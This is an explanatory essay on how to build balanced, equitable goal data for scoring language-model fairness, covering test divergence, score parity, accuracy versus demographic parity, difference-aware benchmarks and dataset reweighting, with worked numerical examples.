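# Balanced and equitable goal data for judging the fairness of language models

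## How a language model is scored against goal text

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt, and its text may treat one group of people worse than another. For example, it may use harsher language about Muslims than about other people, or refer to a female scientist as "he". To measure these faults, evaluators often compare the model's text with goal text, which represents what the model should have written. The score therefore depends on both the model and the goal text, and a model can score well by reproducing any unfairness the goal text contains.

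Sicilia and Alikhani (2023), in *Learning to Generate Equitable Text in Dialogue from Biased Training Data*, ran one such evaluation on a picture game called GuessWhat?!. Two players look at the same photograph, and one of them knows which object in it is the target. The other asks yes/no questions, up to eight by default, and then guesses the object. A large existing collection of human games showed what people had asked about each photograph. The researchers had a trained model ask the questions and an automated player answer them, then scanned the dialogues for gendered words. The female list had nine entries, including "she", "her" and "gals". A photograph counted as showing a woman or girl when every human dialogue about it contained a word from the list. The model made an error if it never used a listed word for such a photograph, or used one where it did not belong. Men appear in these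 photographs about twice as often as women, and models trained on them tend to default to male pronouns.

The *context* is whatever the model has before it writes, which here is a photograph with its secret object and elsewhere may be a prompt, a topic or the earlier turns of a conversation. The *goal distribution* is the probability distribution over contexts and texts that the model ought to match, and the goal data (here, the human games) are a sample from it. The *protected attribute*, written A, is a characteristic such as gender, race or religion, with A = 1 if the context shows it and A = 0 if not. If A = 1 marks photographs of women, for example, A = 0 covers photographs of men and of bookshelves. Sicilia and Alikhani define A by presence or absence, instead of comparing one group with another, so that an evaluator can consider races or religions one at a time. They also let A be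 uncertain given the context, because a photograph does not always make clear the gender of the person in it.

A *test*, written h, is any procedure that takes a text and returns a number from 0 to 1. The *test divergence* is the average absolute difference between the test's result on the goal text and its result on the model's text for the same context:

TD = E|h(D) − h(D′)|

Here D is the goal text, D′ is the model's text, and E is the average over contexts and texts. We can illustrate the arithmetic with five invented photographs, each with a dialogue cut down to one question. The test returns 1 if the text contains a word from the female list and 0 otherwise.

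| Photograph | Goal text | Model's text | h(D) | h(D′) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a tennis racket | Is it the woman? | Is it the man? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog beside a bicycle | Is it an animal? | Is it the dog? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Girl eating cake | Is she holding it? | Is it in front of the girl? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Man on a surfboard | Is he wearing it? | Is she wearing it? | 0 | 1 | 1 |
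| Shelf of books | Is it red? | Is it on the top row? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The differences add up to 2, and 2 divided by 5 gives a test divergence of 0.4. The model and the people each used female words in two of the five texts, so comparing only those totals would have shown nothing wrong. The test divergence detects the mismatch because it takes the difference in each context before averaging. Tests with intermediate values work the same way. If a toxicity classifier returns 0.1 for the goal text and 0.4 for the model's, that item adds 0.3 to the sum.

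Even a model that matches the goal perfectly can have a test divergence above zero. Suppose half of all human players ask about colour when they see a certain photograph, and the model also does so half the time. A human dialogue and a model dialogue, drawn independently, will disagree on this point half the time, so the photograph contributes 0.5 on average. A low test divergence is therefore good evidence of a match on the chosen test, but a high one can come from either a bad model or goal text that varies a great deal.

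In the real experiment, the test recorded errors in naming gender, so it took A as an input along with the text. On a scale of 0 to 100, a model trained with an established method had a test divergence of 28.8 for the female attribute and 33.5 for the male one. A second method, designed to reduce this divergence, lowered it to 27.2 and 29.7.

### From human-like text to equitable text

Sicilia and Alikhani (2022) had introduced the test divergence a year earlier in *LEATHER*, a mathematical framework for learning to write dialogue. At the time, they wanted generated dialogue to be more human-like. A model that learns only to win the game repeats itself, and one that learns only to predict the next word tends to write blandly. Neither training objective measures whether the dialogue as a whole resembles what people say. The framework lets the evaluator pick several tests in advance, one for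 each quality that matters, and add up their divergences.

Many familiar measures are special cases of test divergence, including BLEU, a standard score for how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference. The human text overlaps completely with itself, so h(D) is always 1, and the test divergence is 1 minus the model's average BLEU score. Another test might return the share of questions that concern colour. If that share is a quarter for people and three quarters for the model, the item contributes 0.5. The test can also be a human judge who rates both dialogues. The full formula has an extra term for whatever else affects the result, such as which judge did the rating.

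In this earlier work the goal distribution was usually human dialogue, which makes sense if the aim is to sound human. When the two researchers turned to fairness in 2023, they kept the formula but objected to this goal because an evaluator cannot assume that human dialogue is equitable. A model that perfectly copied an unfair corpus would have a very low test divergence and still be unfair. They therefore required the goal to meet two conditions. It must be balanced, meaning that A = 1 and A = 0 are equally likely. It must also satisfy score parity, meaning that the average of a chosen score, such as toxicity or error in naming gender, is the same when A = 1 as when A = 0. A goal distribution that meets both conditions is an *equitable goal* for that score. The five photographs above are not balanced, since two show a woman or girl and three do not. For the real experiment, Sicilia and Alikhani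 discarded surplus items until A = 1 and A = 0 were equally common, which left about 3,200 items for the female attribute and 6,400 for the male one.

### Groups in the context and groups in the output

The evaluation measures how a model writes when the context already shows a member of a demographic group, such as the woman in the GuessWhat?! photograph. It is easily confused with a measurement of which groups the model invents when the context names none. To measure the latter, an evaluator gives the model an open prompt many times and counts the people in its responses. The shares of the demographic groups among those people are the *composition* of the output.

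In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked each of six frontier language models 30 times to create a chief executive in the United States. Between 77% and 100% of the characters, depending on the model, were women. A balanced goal cannot determine whether that is too many. Balance means that the evaluator tests the model equally often on contexts with and without the attribute, not that half of the characters must be women. A model could name gender without error on a balanced set of photographs and still make every chief executive a woman. An even split among its chief executives would also not show that it names gender correctly in photographs.

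What counts as a mistake also differs. If a photograph shows a woman and the model writes "he", that text is wrong. An invented chief executive has no true gender, so no single character is an error, as Zheng and colleagues point out, and only the distribution of genders over many runs can be criticized.

The gender-naming test gives meaningless results on open prompts. A request for a chief executive shows no gender, so A = 0 whether the protected attribute is female or male. Any woman the model invents would then count as an error on the female test, and any man as an error on the male test. To score open prompts, an evaluator needs target shares, the proportions that the composition ought to meet. Balance and score parity don't provide these shares, so the evaluator has to get them from another source.

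### Where current evaluations get their goal

Few evaluators speak of a goal distribution, but every fairness score implies some standard. In their survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) complained that many methods assume a desirable criterion without stating the social values behind it. Their example is the idea that a model's output should not depend on any social group in the input. The survey's closest criterion to goal text is "replicated distributions", under which a model writing about a given group should use each neutral word as often as a reference dataset does. This definition does not require the dataset to be fair, which is the same gap that Sicilia and Alikhani tried to close with their two conditions.

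Paired prompts are a popular way to score a model without separate goal text. The evaluator writes two prompts that differ only in the protected attribute and compares the answers, using each answer as the goal for the other. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, does this with 9,346 patient descriptions. The main comparison changes the patient's gender and first name but keeps the clinical content the same. Because either change could cause a difference in the answers, further runs on two of the models change only the gender or only the name. An evaluator can use this method to detect that a model treats two patients differently, but needs other evidence to tell whether either answer is right. A model that underestimated every patient's urgency to the same degree would pass.

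*Position* (2026), a paper on fairness evaluation for generative models, identifies the underlying assumption that behaviour should stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. The paper also recommends controlling the random choices the model makes while writing. Otherwise evaluators cannot separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the group, which is again the problem of the non-zero floor, since two runs of the same prompt may also differ.

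Giving everyone the same response is sometimes the wrong goal, for instance when a medical question has a different correct answer for women and for men. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in gender (female or male) or race (black or white) and labeled each pair. "Invariant" pairs should receive the same response, "dependent" pairs need a response that uses the demographic information, and "agnostic" pairs can receive either. The researchers concede that these labels reflect contestable claims about when a person's group should change an answer. They plan to publish the pairs but withhold their scoring rubrics, to avoid presenting their own judgments as ground truth.

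Demir and colleagues also show that a small divergence on one test is weak evidence about another. One of their training methods pushes the model towards the same next word under both prompts of a pair. The resulting model did well on benchmarks that force a choice between fixed answers, but trailed substantially when other language models judged its free-form responses. It had added short demographic phrases to answers that otherwise overlapped.

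In a benchmark with reference answers, the goal text for each item is the correct answer. The best-known such benchmark for bias is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as 58,492 hand-made items covering nine kinds of social bias. Some items deliberately leave out the information needed to answer. For example, if a passage mentions a boy and a girl without indicating their abilities, and the question is who is bad at maths, the correct answer is that this can't be known. If the test is correctness, the goal text always scores 1 and the test divergence is the model's error rate. BBQ is still used for frontier models, and is one of three bias and integrity evaluations listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

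A goal can also be a bare number. HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, includes a measure of demographic representation that counts male and female words in a model's output and compares their shares with a reference distribution. The reference is uniform. With n_m male words and n_f female words, the score is

½ |n_m/(n_m + n_f) − ½| + ½ |n_f/(n_m + n_f) − ½|

Doan and colleagues applied the formula to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, using a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. They counted 3,257 male words and 2,464 female ones, a male share of about 57%. This gave a score of 0.069, which they interpreted as a slight bias towards men. The formula sets an equal split as the goal by subtracting 0.5 from each share. If the targets were instead 0.57 and 0.43, on the ground that the questions happen to concern men more often, the same output would score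 almost exactly zero. The count also combines two things that Zheng and colleagues separate, because a male word in an answer may refer to a man named in the question or to one the model made up.

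## Choosing what must be equal between groups

Under HELM's formula, a model should use male and female words equally often. An evaluator could instead require equal toxicity or equal accuracy, and the same text may meet one requirement and fail another. Someone has to decide which quality of the goal text should be equal between groups before anyone can call it equitable.

### Score parity and the parity gap

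Sicilia and Alikhani, who go on to prove a link between parity and test divergence, start from the idea that a system should use language "in the same way" whatever the protected attribute. They admit that "way" is vague. The score, s, makes it precise: it takes a text D and the value of the attribute, and returns a number from 0 to 1. Goal text satisfies *score parity* if

E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] = E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]

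The left side averages over contexts without the attribute and the right side over contexts with it. The *parity gap* is the absolute difference between the two averages:

Δ = |E[s(D, 0) | A = 0] − E[s(D, 1) | A = 1]|

A gap of 0 means parity, and the largest possible gap is 1. For an attribute such as race, the evaluator computes one gap for each race, and the data are equitable only if every gap is 0.

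Suppose the attribute is Muslim religion and the score comes from a toxicity classifier. If texts about Muslims average 0.30 and all other texts average 0.10, the gap is 0.20, provided the classifier is equally reliable on both. The score depends only on the text, not on the value of A. A sentiment score, which rates how positive a text is, works the same way. Parity on such scores is a form of *demographic parity*, an older criterion for programs that sort people into categories. A lender's program satisfies demographic parity if it approves the same share of applicants from each group.

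To check whether text names gender correctly, the score has to know the attribute. Let v(D) be 1 if the text contains a word from the female list and 0 otherwise. The error score is

s = |A − v(D)|

This score equals 1 for either mistake counted in the GuessWhat?! experiment, a missing female word or a misplaced one. Its average in each group is that group's error rate, so parity on this score is a form of *accuracy parity*, which requires a program to be wrong equally often for each group.

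### The same data under two scores

The two kinds of score can disagree completely. The table compares four versions of a hypothetical balanced data set, with 100 goal texts for contexts about women and 100 for other contexts. The "word gap" uses the score "contains a female word", and the "error gap" uses the error score.

| Goal text | Texts with a female word, women | Texts with a female word, others | Word gap | Error rate, women | Error rate, others | Error gap |
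|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 95 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Almost no female words | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Mostly reversed | 5 | 95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The mostly correct text is badly inequitable by the word score and perfectly equitable by the error score. The evaluator can't tell from the data which score is right, and has to decide whether women should receive the same words as everyone else or the same accuracy. For gendered words, it should surely be the same accuracy. An evaluator who chose the word score would reject the best of the four datasets and could accept one that rarely mentions women.

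The error score also has a weakness. Text that gets gender wrong 95% of the time for both groups has an error gap of 0, because parity measures only the difference between the two error rates. Random text passes on both scores. An evaluator therefore has to require low error as well as equal error.

Demir and colleagues saw something similar in a trained model. They began with a small model fine-tuned on conversations that never referred to a human being. It treated demographic groups alike, but it was unhelpful, and a model that does little for anyone can easily treat groups equally. When they trained it further to give answers that a reward model (a program that rates responses) would score highly, both the quality of its answers and the differences between groups increased.

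### What equal rates cost in accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that demographic parity forces errors whenever the correct answers are distributed differently in the two groups. They consider a program that predicts a yes/no fact about each person. The *base rate* of a group, b, is the share of its members for whom the true answer is yes. If the program says yes equally often for both groups, its error rates satisfy

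Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |b₀ − b₁|

If a program answers yes at the same rate for two groups whose true rates differ, at least one group must have an error rate of half the difference or more. Suppose the true answer is yes for 20% of one group and 60% of the other, and the program answers yes for 40% of each. Its yes rate is 20 percentage points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second, so at least 20% of its answers are wrong in each. Changing the common rate lowers this minimum for one group only by raising it for the other, and the two error rates always add up to at least the 40-point difference.

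The bound adds the groups' error rates without weighting them by size. A program's overall error can look small even when most of the errors affect a minority group.

Zhao and Gordon also cover programs that come close to demographic parity without reaching it. The two groups' error rates must then sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the parity gap. They tested the trade-off on US census records from 1994, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned $50,000 or more. An ordinary neural network that predicted who earned this much had a parity gap of 0.189 between men and women, and its two error rates summed to 0.275. They then penalized the network for retaining information about gender. Under the heaviest penalty, the parity gap fell to 0.028, but the sum of the error rates rose to 0.360. The difference between the two error rates barely changed, from 0.115 to 0.112, so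 in this experiment moving closer to demographic parity did not produce accuracy parity.

For gendered words the bound is as severe as it can be, since the fact to be stated is the attribute itself. Every context about a woman calls for a female word and no other context does, so the base rates are 1 and 0. If p₁ is the share of texts about women that contain a female word and p₀ the share of other texts that do, the error rates are 1 − p₁ and p₀. Their sum is

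1 − (p₁ − p₀)

For the mostly correct text, this gives 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, which equals the summed errors, 0.05 + 0.05. Each percentage point removed from the word gap adds one percentage point to the summed errors, and closing the gap entirely brings the sum to 1, as in the random text and the text with almost no female words. Sicilia and Alikhani therefore use accuracy parity for language that necessarily reveals the attribute, such as pronouns and religious terms.

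If no group should receive toxic text, however, the base rate of toxicity is zero for both groups and the bound imposes no constraint. Demographic parity is therefore a sensible requirement for qualities that should not depend on the group, but it is harmful when applied to content that must differ between groups.

An evaluator who settles on accuracy still has a choice to make, because a program can predict yes too often or no too often, and people may care more about one of these mistakes. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova about two stricter requirements. The first is that, among people with the same true answer, the program is equally likely to predict yes in both groups. The second is that its yes predictions are equally reliable for both groups, and so are its no predictions. When base rates differ between the groups, no imperfect yes/no program can meet both requirements.

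### When the right answer depends on the group

Gendered words are the clearest example of content that should differ between groups, but there are many others. The US military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives men and women the same answer about whether they are subject to it is wrong for one group. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 are based on the idea that groups should be treated the same.

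One benchmark suite tests whether a model can recognize when a difference between groups matters. It has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering two groups and a third option for no difference. The correct answer is one of the groups in half of each set and the third option in the other half. Four sets have factual answers. One question in these sets asks to which group a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director, Presbyterians or Reform Jews. The answers in the other four depend on values, such as whether more effort should go into recruiting Black Americans as management analysts.

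*Difference awareness* is the share of correct answers on the questions where the groups do differ. A model that always chose "no difference" would score 0. *Contextual awareness* penalizes the opposite fault. If c is the number of correct distinctions and u the number of times the model singled out a group when it should not have, the measure is

c / (c + u)

Random guessing gives one third on both.

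Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on two established fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling a model to avoid bias nearly always made its difference awareness worse. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness and lowered contextual awareness.

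Newer models still have the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, gave the four value-based sets to ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They also tried three follow-up prompts. Two asked the model to answer again without bias or stereotypes, and the third repeated the question. Averaged over the three prompts, difference awareness fell in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and question set. GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on the recruitment questions dropped from 76.8% to 24.8%. Some of the decline may come from being asked twice, since one of the prompts didn't mention bias.

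Zhang and colleagues suspect that models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore split the task in two, first asking the model whether group membership matters in the situation and then asking for its answer. In 28 of the 40 combinations, this method gave the highest difference awareness of the five they compared. It also led models to distinguish between groups when they should not have. On the recruitment questions, GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness rose to 89.7%, but its accuracy over both halves of the set fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. In the first step, it answered that group membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, when it mattered in only half.

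These scores depend on how the evaluator formats the question. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, asked 13 models the same questions in 22 formats, varying, for example, whether letters or bullets marked the choices and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. They ran each format five times. For a typical model and question set, format accounted for about 90% of the variation in the difference-awareness score, and chance accounted for the rest. This is variation within one model, so it does not mean that formats matter more than models do. But the models' rankings also changed a great deal between formats, so small differences between their scores are hard to trust.

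The value-based sets raise a further difficulty, because someone who opposes affirmative action will reject some of the "correct" answers. Wang and colleagues accept this, let evaluators choose the sets that fit their own values, and advise against averaging across all eight.

Before choosing a score, someone assembling goal data has to decide for each context whether the group should make a difference. A score that ignores the group attribute is enough when it shouldn't, but when it should, the score has to measure whether the text is correct. Using a single toxicity or word-count score for both kinds of context would penalize goal text for differences that are correct.

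### What equal averages hide

Score parity compares only averages, so it can hold even when the texts about two groups are very different. Suppose 100 texts about other people each have a toxicity of 0.10, while 90 of 100 texts about Muslims score 0 and the other ten score 1. Both groups average 0.10, so the parity gap is 0, but only the texts about Muslims include extreme abuse. Strict demographic parity would rule this out because it requires the output to be independent of the group. Equal averages guarantee that independence for a yes/no output but not for a graded score.

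Rarer outputs are even harder to detect. If one text in a thousand contains a threat, it changes the average toxicity by at most 0.001. The remedy is to use a different score, such as one that equals 1 if toxicity exceeds 0.8 and 0 otherwise. In the example with ten abusive texts, the gap on this score is 0.10. Very rare outputs also require a large sample, because a few hundred texts may well contain none.

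Opposite faults can also cancel out. Suppose texts about men average 0.5 on a sentiment score for both scientists and nurses, while texts about women average 0.3 for scientists and 0.7 for nurses. If the two occupations are equally common, texts about women also average 0.5 overall, so the gap is 0 even though the texts disparage women in one job and flatter them in the other. Computing the gap separately for each occupation would reveal a difference of 0.2 in both. The same cancellation is built into some benchmark scores. Bias scores for BBQ, a question-answering benchmark, run from −1 to 1, and a model scores near the ideal value of 0 if its errors go against stereotypes as often as with them. Tang and colleagues found that for one model, GLM 4.7 Flash, the sign of the score in several categories depended on the question format.

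Demir and colleagues tried to train a model directly for equal averages. One of their methods used "invariant" pairs of prompts, which deserve the same response, and pushed the average rewards of the two sets of answers closer together. Its remaining failures included answers that differed in substance and remarks about identity that appeared in only one version. This may be partly because the reward model uses a different scale for each prompt. A refined method swapped the demographic words in one set of answers so that the reward model could rate both sets under the same prompt. The language models that judged the answers rated this method best, though it still left some unrequested commentary about demographics.

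### Fixing the criterion for one use

A language model answers medical questions, drafts emails and writes stories, and each task may call for a different kind of equality. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue that no general-purpose model can satisfy even one nontrivial measure of fairness across all such tasks.

Anthis and colleagues begin their argument by noting that error rates and approval rates are always rates over some set of people. The developer of a program that predicts reoffending can adjust it to be fair to the residents of one jurisdiction, but usually cannot ensure that it will be fair elsewhere. They cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can perform fairly on every data distribution it might be applied to. A general-purpose language model has no identifiable target population, either in its training text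 or among its users.

The uses also have conflicting requirements. Gender should play no part in a lending decision, but a doctor may need it, and so may someone drafting an email about a conflict in which gender matters. Removing information about gender to make lending fair would make the medical answer worse, and removing every attribute that is sensitive in some use would leave the model of little use for anything. Developers would have to change how the model uses gender in one task without changing it in the others, which Anthis and colleagues consider infeasible with current methods. Each combination of attributes, such as race and gender, would add more work.

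This is a weaker kind of impossibility than Zhao and Gordon's. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that new frameworks might avoid the obstacles. There is already some evidence against their point about feasibility. When Demir and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of prompts and applied their equalizing methods only to pairs that deserved the same response, the model maintained the quality of its answers where the demographic information was relevant. They worked with a small model and two attributes, so this is far from a general solution. It suggests that training can make a model ignore gender in some requests and use it in others, although it does not supply the missing population.

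An evaluator doesn't need a criterion for every use. A goal distribution specifies the contexts, so the evaluator only has to add an attribute and a score. For the picture game GuessWhat?!, "equal error in naming gender over these photographs" is a definite requirement that goal text can meet. Anthis and colleagues take much the same position and recommend evaluations tied to particular uses and the harms that may arise in them.

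The drawback is that the result applies only to the use in question. For example, a hospital that uses a model for triage could require that it underestimate urgency equally often for women and men, and check this on its own patients' records. The hospital would learn little from that check about the fairness of the discharge letters the same model writes. The result may also no longer hold when a developer connects the model to another program, because two components that each satisfy a fairness criterion can form a system that violates it.

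## Balancing the goal data over the protected attribute

Once an evaluator has chosen a score, the next decision is how much each group should count. Most collections of text contain far more about some groups than about others. Because the test divergence is an average, a small group has little influence on it. Balance prevents this by making A = 1 and A = 0 equally likely:

Pr(A = 1) = Pr(A = 0) = ½

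To see what balance does, split the test divergence by group. If TD₁ is the average difference over contexts with A = 1, and TD₀ the average over the rest, then

TD = Pr(A = 1) · TD₁ + Pr(A = 0) · TD₀

Suppose the goal text never makes an error in naming gender, while the model makes one in 40% of contexts about women and in none of the others. If 5% of the contexts are about women, the test divergence is 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. If half of them are, it is 0.20. The model and its parity gap of 0.40 are the same in both cases, but anyone who saw only the 0.02 would probably think the model nearly faultless. With unbalanced data, the gap can be as large as the test divergence divided by the smaller group's share, which in the first case is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.40.

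Sicilia and Alikhani require balance so that the evaluation gives both values of the attribute the same priority. An evaluator could instead report TD₁ and TD₀ separately, without weights. But anyone who ranks models or trains one to reduce the divergence needs a single number, and that number depends on the weights.

Collecting equal numbers also makes the result more precise. If 5% of 1,000 contexts are about women, the evaluator measures the 40% error rate on only 50 of them, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With 500 contexts about women, the margin is about 4 points.

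### Balanced and representative data

Balanced data deliberately do not match each group's real-world share. If 5% of the photographs that people submit to a system show women, the system will make this error in 2% of cases, not the 20% that balanced data suggest. To estimate how a system will perform in use, an evaluator needs *representative* data, in which each group appears about as often as it will in practice.

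Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it reaches the market, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Goal data can be used for this evaluation.

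*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, it postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 but left the data-governance obligations unchanged, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. It also added Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This matters for balance because providers must know people's religion or ethnicity to balance records by those attributes.

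An evaluator can compute both the balanced and the representative figure from the same data. Suppose an evaluator collects 500 contexts about women and 500 others, and the test divergence with equal weights is 0.20. If 5% of contexts in the representative distribution are about women, the evaluator can recover the representative figure by giving each context about women a weight of 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9, which gives 0.02. This works only if the contexts are representative within each group. If the 500 contexts about women all came from fashion magazines, the evaluator would learn little from either figure about a system for news photographs.

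### Balancing the subject as well

Data can be balanced by gender and still associate each gender with particular subjects. A data set of 400 male doctors, 100 male nurses, 100 female doctors and 400 female nurses has 500 men and 500 women, but 80% of the men are doctors and 80% of the women are nurses. A model that ignored all evidence of gender and wrote "he" about doctors and "she" about nurses would be right 80% of the time for both men and women. With 250 people in each of the four groups, it would be right only half the time. The first data set hides much of the model's stereotyping because the stereotype is true of most people in it.

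An association between gender and subject can also create a parity gap in the goal text. Suppose text about nurses has an average toxicity of 0.30 and text about doctors 0.10, whatever the person's gender. If nurses are the subject of 20% of the text about men and 80% of the text about women, the average toxicity is 0.14 for men and 0.26 for women. The gap of 0.12 is real, but it comes entirely from the higher toxicity of text about nurses.

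Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, describe a way to remove such an association. With y for the subject and z for the group, each item receives the weight

P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

An item's weight is the share its cell would have if subject and group were unrelated, divided by the cell's actual share. For a male doctor, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.625. For a male nurse, it is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.5. Female nurses get 0.625 and female doctors 2.5, so each cell counts as 250 items after weighting.

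These weights make gender and occupation independent but do not change the overall share of either. The result is balanced by gender here only because the original data had equal numbers of men and women. If two thirds of the people had been men, men would still have two thirds of the total weight. To also balance the data by gender, the evaluator replaces P(z) in the formula with ½.

In *Balancing out Bias*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) distinguish four kinds of balance for training classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. The table applies each kind to a hypothetical set of 1,200 items by removing surplus items.

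| Kind of balance | Male doctors | Male nurses | Female doctors | Female nurses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Balanced demographics | 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 800 |
| Conditional balance | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| Joint balance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Equal opportunity | 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 700 |

Balanced demographics equalizes only the numbers of men and women, which is all Sicilia and Alikhani's definition requires. Conditional balance equalizes them within each occupation, and joint balance equalizes all four cells of the table. (Schrouff and colleagues use "joint balancing" more loosely, for any weighting that makes the two variables independent.) Equal opportunity balances the genders only within the outcome that counts as an advantage, which in this table is being a doctor.

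Han and colleagues tested these methods on short biographies from the web, training a classifier to predict which of 28 professions each person had. They measured the gap between genders in how often the classifier recognized members of the same profession. Without balancing, the gap was 16.0 percentage points. Balanced demographics reduced it only to 15.6. Joint balance reduced it to 7.4, but overall accuracy fell from 82.3% to 74.7% because rare professions now counted as much as common ones. The equal-opportunity method, which amounts to conditional balance when there are many professions, gave a gap of 9.7 points and an accuracy of 79.4%.

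A second data set in the same study resembles the case of the doctors and nurses. It has equal numbers of tweets in African American and Standard American English, and equal numbers of happy and sad tweets. A sentiment classifier trained on it still had a gap of 31.0 points between the two varieties. Reweighting the combinations of variety and sentiment lowered the gap to 21.5 points.

Conditional balance is usually the better choice if the evaluator wants to know whether a model responds to a person's gender or to their occupation. However, it requires a list of the subjects that matter, and the number of cells grows quickly. With 28 professions and two genders there are 56 cells, and distinguishing three settings, such as home, work and sport, makes 168. The 3,200 items in the female test set for GuessWhat?! would average 19 per cell, and some cells would surely be empty.

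Balancing the subject alone can undo balance by gender. In an example adapted from Schrouff and colleagues, all 250 nurses and 250 of the 750 doctors are women, so women make up half of the 1,000 people. If an evaluator equalizes the numbers of nurses and doctors without regard to gender, two thirds of the people will be women.

### Stereotyped associations in the contexts

Even conditional balance does not determine which contexts to include. WinoBias, a set of sentences for testing whether models link occupations with genders, can supply every sentence in both a "he" and a "she" version. These pairs are perfectly balanced in every subject, but the sentences still contain many words, such as "nurse" and "mechanic", that appear more often near one pronoun in ordinary text.

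Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?*, tried removing such words. They used the Pile, a large public collection of training text, to measure how strongly each word is associated with the two pronouns:

δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur near each other and how often they would by chance. A positive δ means that the word is more strongly associated with "she", and a negative δ means that it is more strongly associated with "he". The researchers then discarded every sentence containing a word whose δ was beyond a chosen threshold in either direction. At their strictest threshold, only 409 of 1,586 WinoBias sentences remained.

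They also had ChatGPT write new sentences based on 500 words with weak associations. One pair was "We appreciate that he's here" and "We appreciate that she's here". They counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. The 28 models, all from 2024 or earlier, were neutral on only 9% to 41% of the pairs without stereotyped language. Filtering WinoBias raised no model's share of neutral pairs by more than about 6 percentage points.

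The direction of the preference also depended on the sentences. On the filtered WinoBias pairs, the model Pythia 12B preferred the male version 55 percentage points more often than the female one. On the shortest of the new sentences, it preferred the female version by 21 points. Both sets were balanced and excluded strongly gendered words, yet an evaluator would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

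The filter examines words one at a time, so it can miss an association carried by a whole phrase. Belem and colleagues also could not explain the remaining preferences. Their results still show that removing stereotyped words doesn't produce a neutral test. Evaluators have to choose contexts according to what they want to test. They can use stereotyped contexts to see whether a model resists a misleading cue, such as a female mechanic's occupation, and contexts without such cues to see what it does by default. If the system will write about mechanics, the goal data should include mechanics, some of them women.

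### Three or more groups

Three religions cannot each make up half of one data set if every context concerns only one of them, because the shares would add up to 150%. The evaluator therefore has to balance the data separately for each religion, setting A = 1 for that religion and A = 0 for everything else.

Each attribute can have its own test set, as male and female did in the GuessWhat?! experiment. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep a single data set and reweight it for each attribute. If a group's share is p, its items receive the weight 1 / (2p) and all others receive 1 / (2(1 − p)), so the group and the rest each count for half of the total. With three religions of equal size, the weights are 1.5 for the religion under test and 0.75 for the other two.

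When each group is compared with the average of the others, a gap of 0 for one group means little. Suppose the average toxicity is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 for three religions of equal size. The second religion has a gap of 0 because the other two also average 0.20, but the first and third each have a gap of 0.15.

Balancing the goal data determines the size of the A = 0 half but not how difficult its contexts are. In GuessWhat?!, a photograph of a bookshelf counts as A = 0 for both genders, and a model is unlikely to call a bookshelf "she". If bookshelves made up most of the A = 0 half, the model would have a low error rate there even if it often mistook men for women.

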